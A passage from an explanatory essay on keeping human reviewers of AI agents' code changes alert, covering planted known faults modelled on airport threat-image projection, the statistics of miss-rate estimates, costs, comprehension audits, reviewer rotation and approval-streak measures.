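Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, but only bursts of frequent targets increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the method. People searched 1,000 scans, 2% of which had targets, without feedback. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 scans among these. Half the scans in these blocks had targets, and people were told whether they had been right. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent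 ones.

They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so they had mainly become more willing to report a target. Sensitivity did improve when researchers repeated the method with baggage screeners and with the specialists who check cervical samples. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen scans, and 400 extra scans per 1,000 is a lot of work.

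Chen and Howe tested whether constant planting could replace a second reader. Each person searched half as many test images as before, and the researchers filled the freed time with images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with letters, people searched for 22.8 seconds before deciding there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted images. But when the researchers used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both increased, with no convincing gain in sensitivity over two readers. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain.

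Becker and colleagues got a better result with fewer planted targets. Students searched for letters that appeared in 10% or 20% of displays, and the researchers mixed in 50 displays with planted targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, the students found 75.6% of the real targets with the added displays and 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O but all the plants were of one letter, they got no better at finding the other. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, and they didn't inspect more of the display. Wolfe's team had similarly found that a water bottle that appeared in 44% of scans didn't help people find a rare gun. So planting dozens of missing error checks might teach reviewers to find missing error checks without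 helping them find the session fault.

### Planting faults among changes labelled "safe"

For agents' code, a team could adapt the airport method like this:

1. It collects real faults that the checker once labelled safe and somebody found later, and adds one to a copy of a new change.
2. It runs the checker on the copy, and uses it only if the checker labels it safe.
3. The reviewer gets the copy in her normal queue, with the label.
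4. Once she has decided, the screen shows her the fault and whether she caught it.
5. She then reviews the original change, which is the only version that can go into the product.

For permission prompts, a tool maker could swap in a harmful command that never runs, as in Anthropic's study.

Suppose that a team plants 200 faults and its reviewers miss 60. The estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%. With fewer plants, the same 30% means much less:

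| Planted faults | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

With ten planted faults, the team couldn't tell whether its reviewers miss one fault in nine or more than half. A set of 200 is enough to judge the team, but if ten people share it, each gets only 20, which is far too few to compare them. The intervals in the table also assume that each planted fault is an independent test, so they will be too narrow if the team reuses the same five faults.

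Comparing individuals takes many planted faults. In their airport data, Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the minimum for a first impression. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. If one "safe" change in 50 has a planted fault, a reviewer must read 5,000 changes to see 100 planted faults. At 13 changes a week, the workload at Vercel before it introduced automatic approval, that would take more than seven years.

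If the team hides the label on a random half of the planted faults, it can also find out whether the label makes reviewers miss more of them. The invented reviewer misses 40% of faults without the label and 80% of those labelled safe. With about 23 planted faults in each half, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the label raised her miss rate only from 40% to 50%, the team would need about 390 in each half for the same chance.

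However, planting faults may change the performance it is meant to measure. Adding 200 to the 9,877 "safe" changes in the earlier example raises the share of faulty ones from 1 in 580 to 1 in 46. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, reviewers will do better while the planted faults are there and may slip back if the team removes them. Evans and colleagues avoided this effect by spreading their cases over nine months. A team that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform should do the same, but a team that wants to keep them alert needs to plant faults more often.

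### What planting costs

Reading 200 extra changes for ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. If this lowered the miss rate on "safe" changes from 50% to 30%, reviewers would catch between three and four more of the 17 real faults in the example, which is roughly ten hours of reading per extra fault caught. That could be worthwhile for login code and wasteful for a colour scheme. The estimate leaves out the work of creating planted faults and the needless objections they may provoke. Holding back 1% more of the sound changes would add about 99 objections.

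Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images where a weapon had been added to loose items in a tray, but 8% of images where it had been added to a bag. A fault planted in a realistic, busy change may likewise be harder to recognise as a plant than one in a small change made for the purpose.

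If reviewers start looking for signs that a fault was planted instead of looking for faults, their scores on planted faults will rise while their reviews get worse. At the airport Buser studied, screeners found more of the planted images over the years. They may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

Telling reviewers about a planted fault can also reassure them too much. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has no planted image. A code reviewer could make the same mistake in the fifth step, when she returns to the original change knowing that the planted fault is gone. Occasionally planting faults without revealing them until later, as in the airport's covert tests, would give her less reason to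 relax.

The worst outcome is for a planted fault to reach customers. An instruction to remove the fault before merging is a weak safeguard, because the reviewer has just approved the change. The merging system should reject the copy of the change that contains the fault, whatever the reviewer decides. The team also has to keep that copy out of shared test systems and away from other agents, which might reuse its code.

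Planted faults can also affect trust between reviewers and the people testing them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the results to evaluate employees. A single miss is also poor evidence of a lapse, because a reviewer who catches 90% of faults has about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten planted faults.

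Punishing misses would also encourage needless objections, since a reviewer can catch every plant by objecting to everything. The airport data had no usable false-alarm rate, so a mild version of this can't be ruled out there. A team should also track how often reviewers object needlessly to real changes. It can tell reviewers that plants exist without revealing which changes have them. Chen and Howe did this in their experiment because they thought a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

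### Audits of what people understand

Planted faults show whether reviewers notice a known problem, but a reviewer might catch every planted fault and still be unable to explain how the product works. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI developers, which would test that understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or development work, study it and then question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student.

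The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. It would come at short notice so that people couldn't cram, and they couldn't use AI to answer. For the login change, an auditor might ask what happens to a customer's other open sessions after a password change. If nobody could explain it, the audit might uncover the fault as well as the gap in understanding.

Auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until its staff could show they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible group's permission to release anything. Individuals would face no discipline, which is meant to discourage cheating and scapegoating.

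Some of the audits would be random. If a share f of all work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,700 hours in total.

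No company has piloted the idea. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if a pilot found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at revealing gaps. Organisers could use planting here too, by having some volunteers prepare for a practice audit using only an AI's summary of the work and checking whether the auditors notice.

The same formula shows why randomly rechecking approved changes is a poor way to measure how often reviewers miss faults in changes labelled safe. If reviewers miss 30% of the 17 faulty changes, about 1 in 1,900 approved "safe" changes has a fault. Even if rechecking missed nothing, a team would have to recheck about 4,500 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. Rechecking can, however, reveal kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

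### Rotation and approval streaks

Yu and colleagues, whose GitHub study found rising approval rates for agents' code, propose rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too large a share of that code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, and between doing the same task with and without AI. They also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work.

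These proposals are plausible because Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, and a change of task might bring it back. But neither Yu's nor Mitchell's paper tests rotation or breaks. Buser's screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, but that study didn't compare them with people who stayed longer. Rotation also has a drawback in code review, because someone new to the login code may be less likely to realise that old sessions should end. It doesn't make faults more common either, so the next reviewer still gets only one faulty change among hundreds labelled "safe".

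Other proposals rely on records that teams already have or could easily collect. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when someone has approved many agents' changes in a row, and charts showing reviewers their own approval rates beside later defects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the first three measures below. None of the four has been through a test as a way to find inattentive reviewers, and each warning sign could have an innocent explanation:

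| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer knows the code better |
| Disagreements with the agent | They become rarer | The agent has improved |
| Requests for more information | They don't increase when more is at stake | The change already came with good evidence |
| Consecutive approvals | The run is unusually long | The changes were all sound |

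Streaks of approvals are especially uninformative for changes labelled "safe". With one faulty change in 580, a reviewer who caught every fault and never objected needlessly would still approve 100 in a row about 84% of the time. With the 200 planted faults mixed in, the same reviewer would do so only about 11% of the time, so a streak would be a much better reason to look at her reviews.
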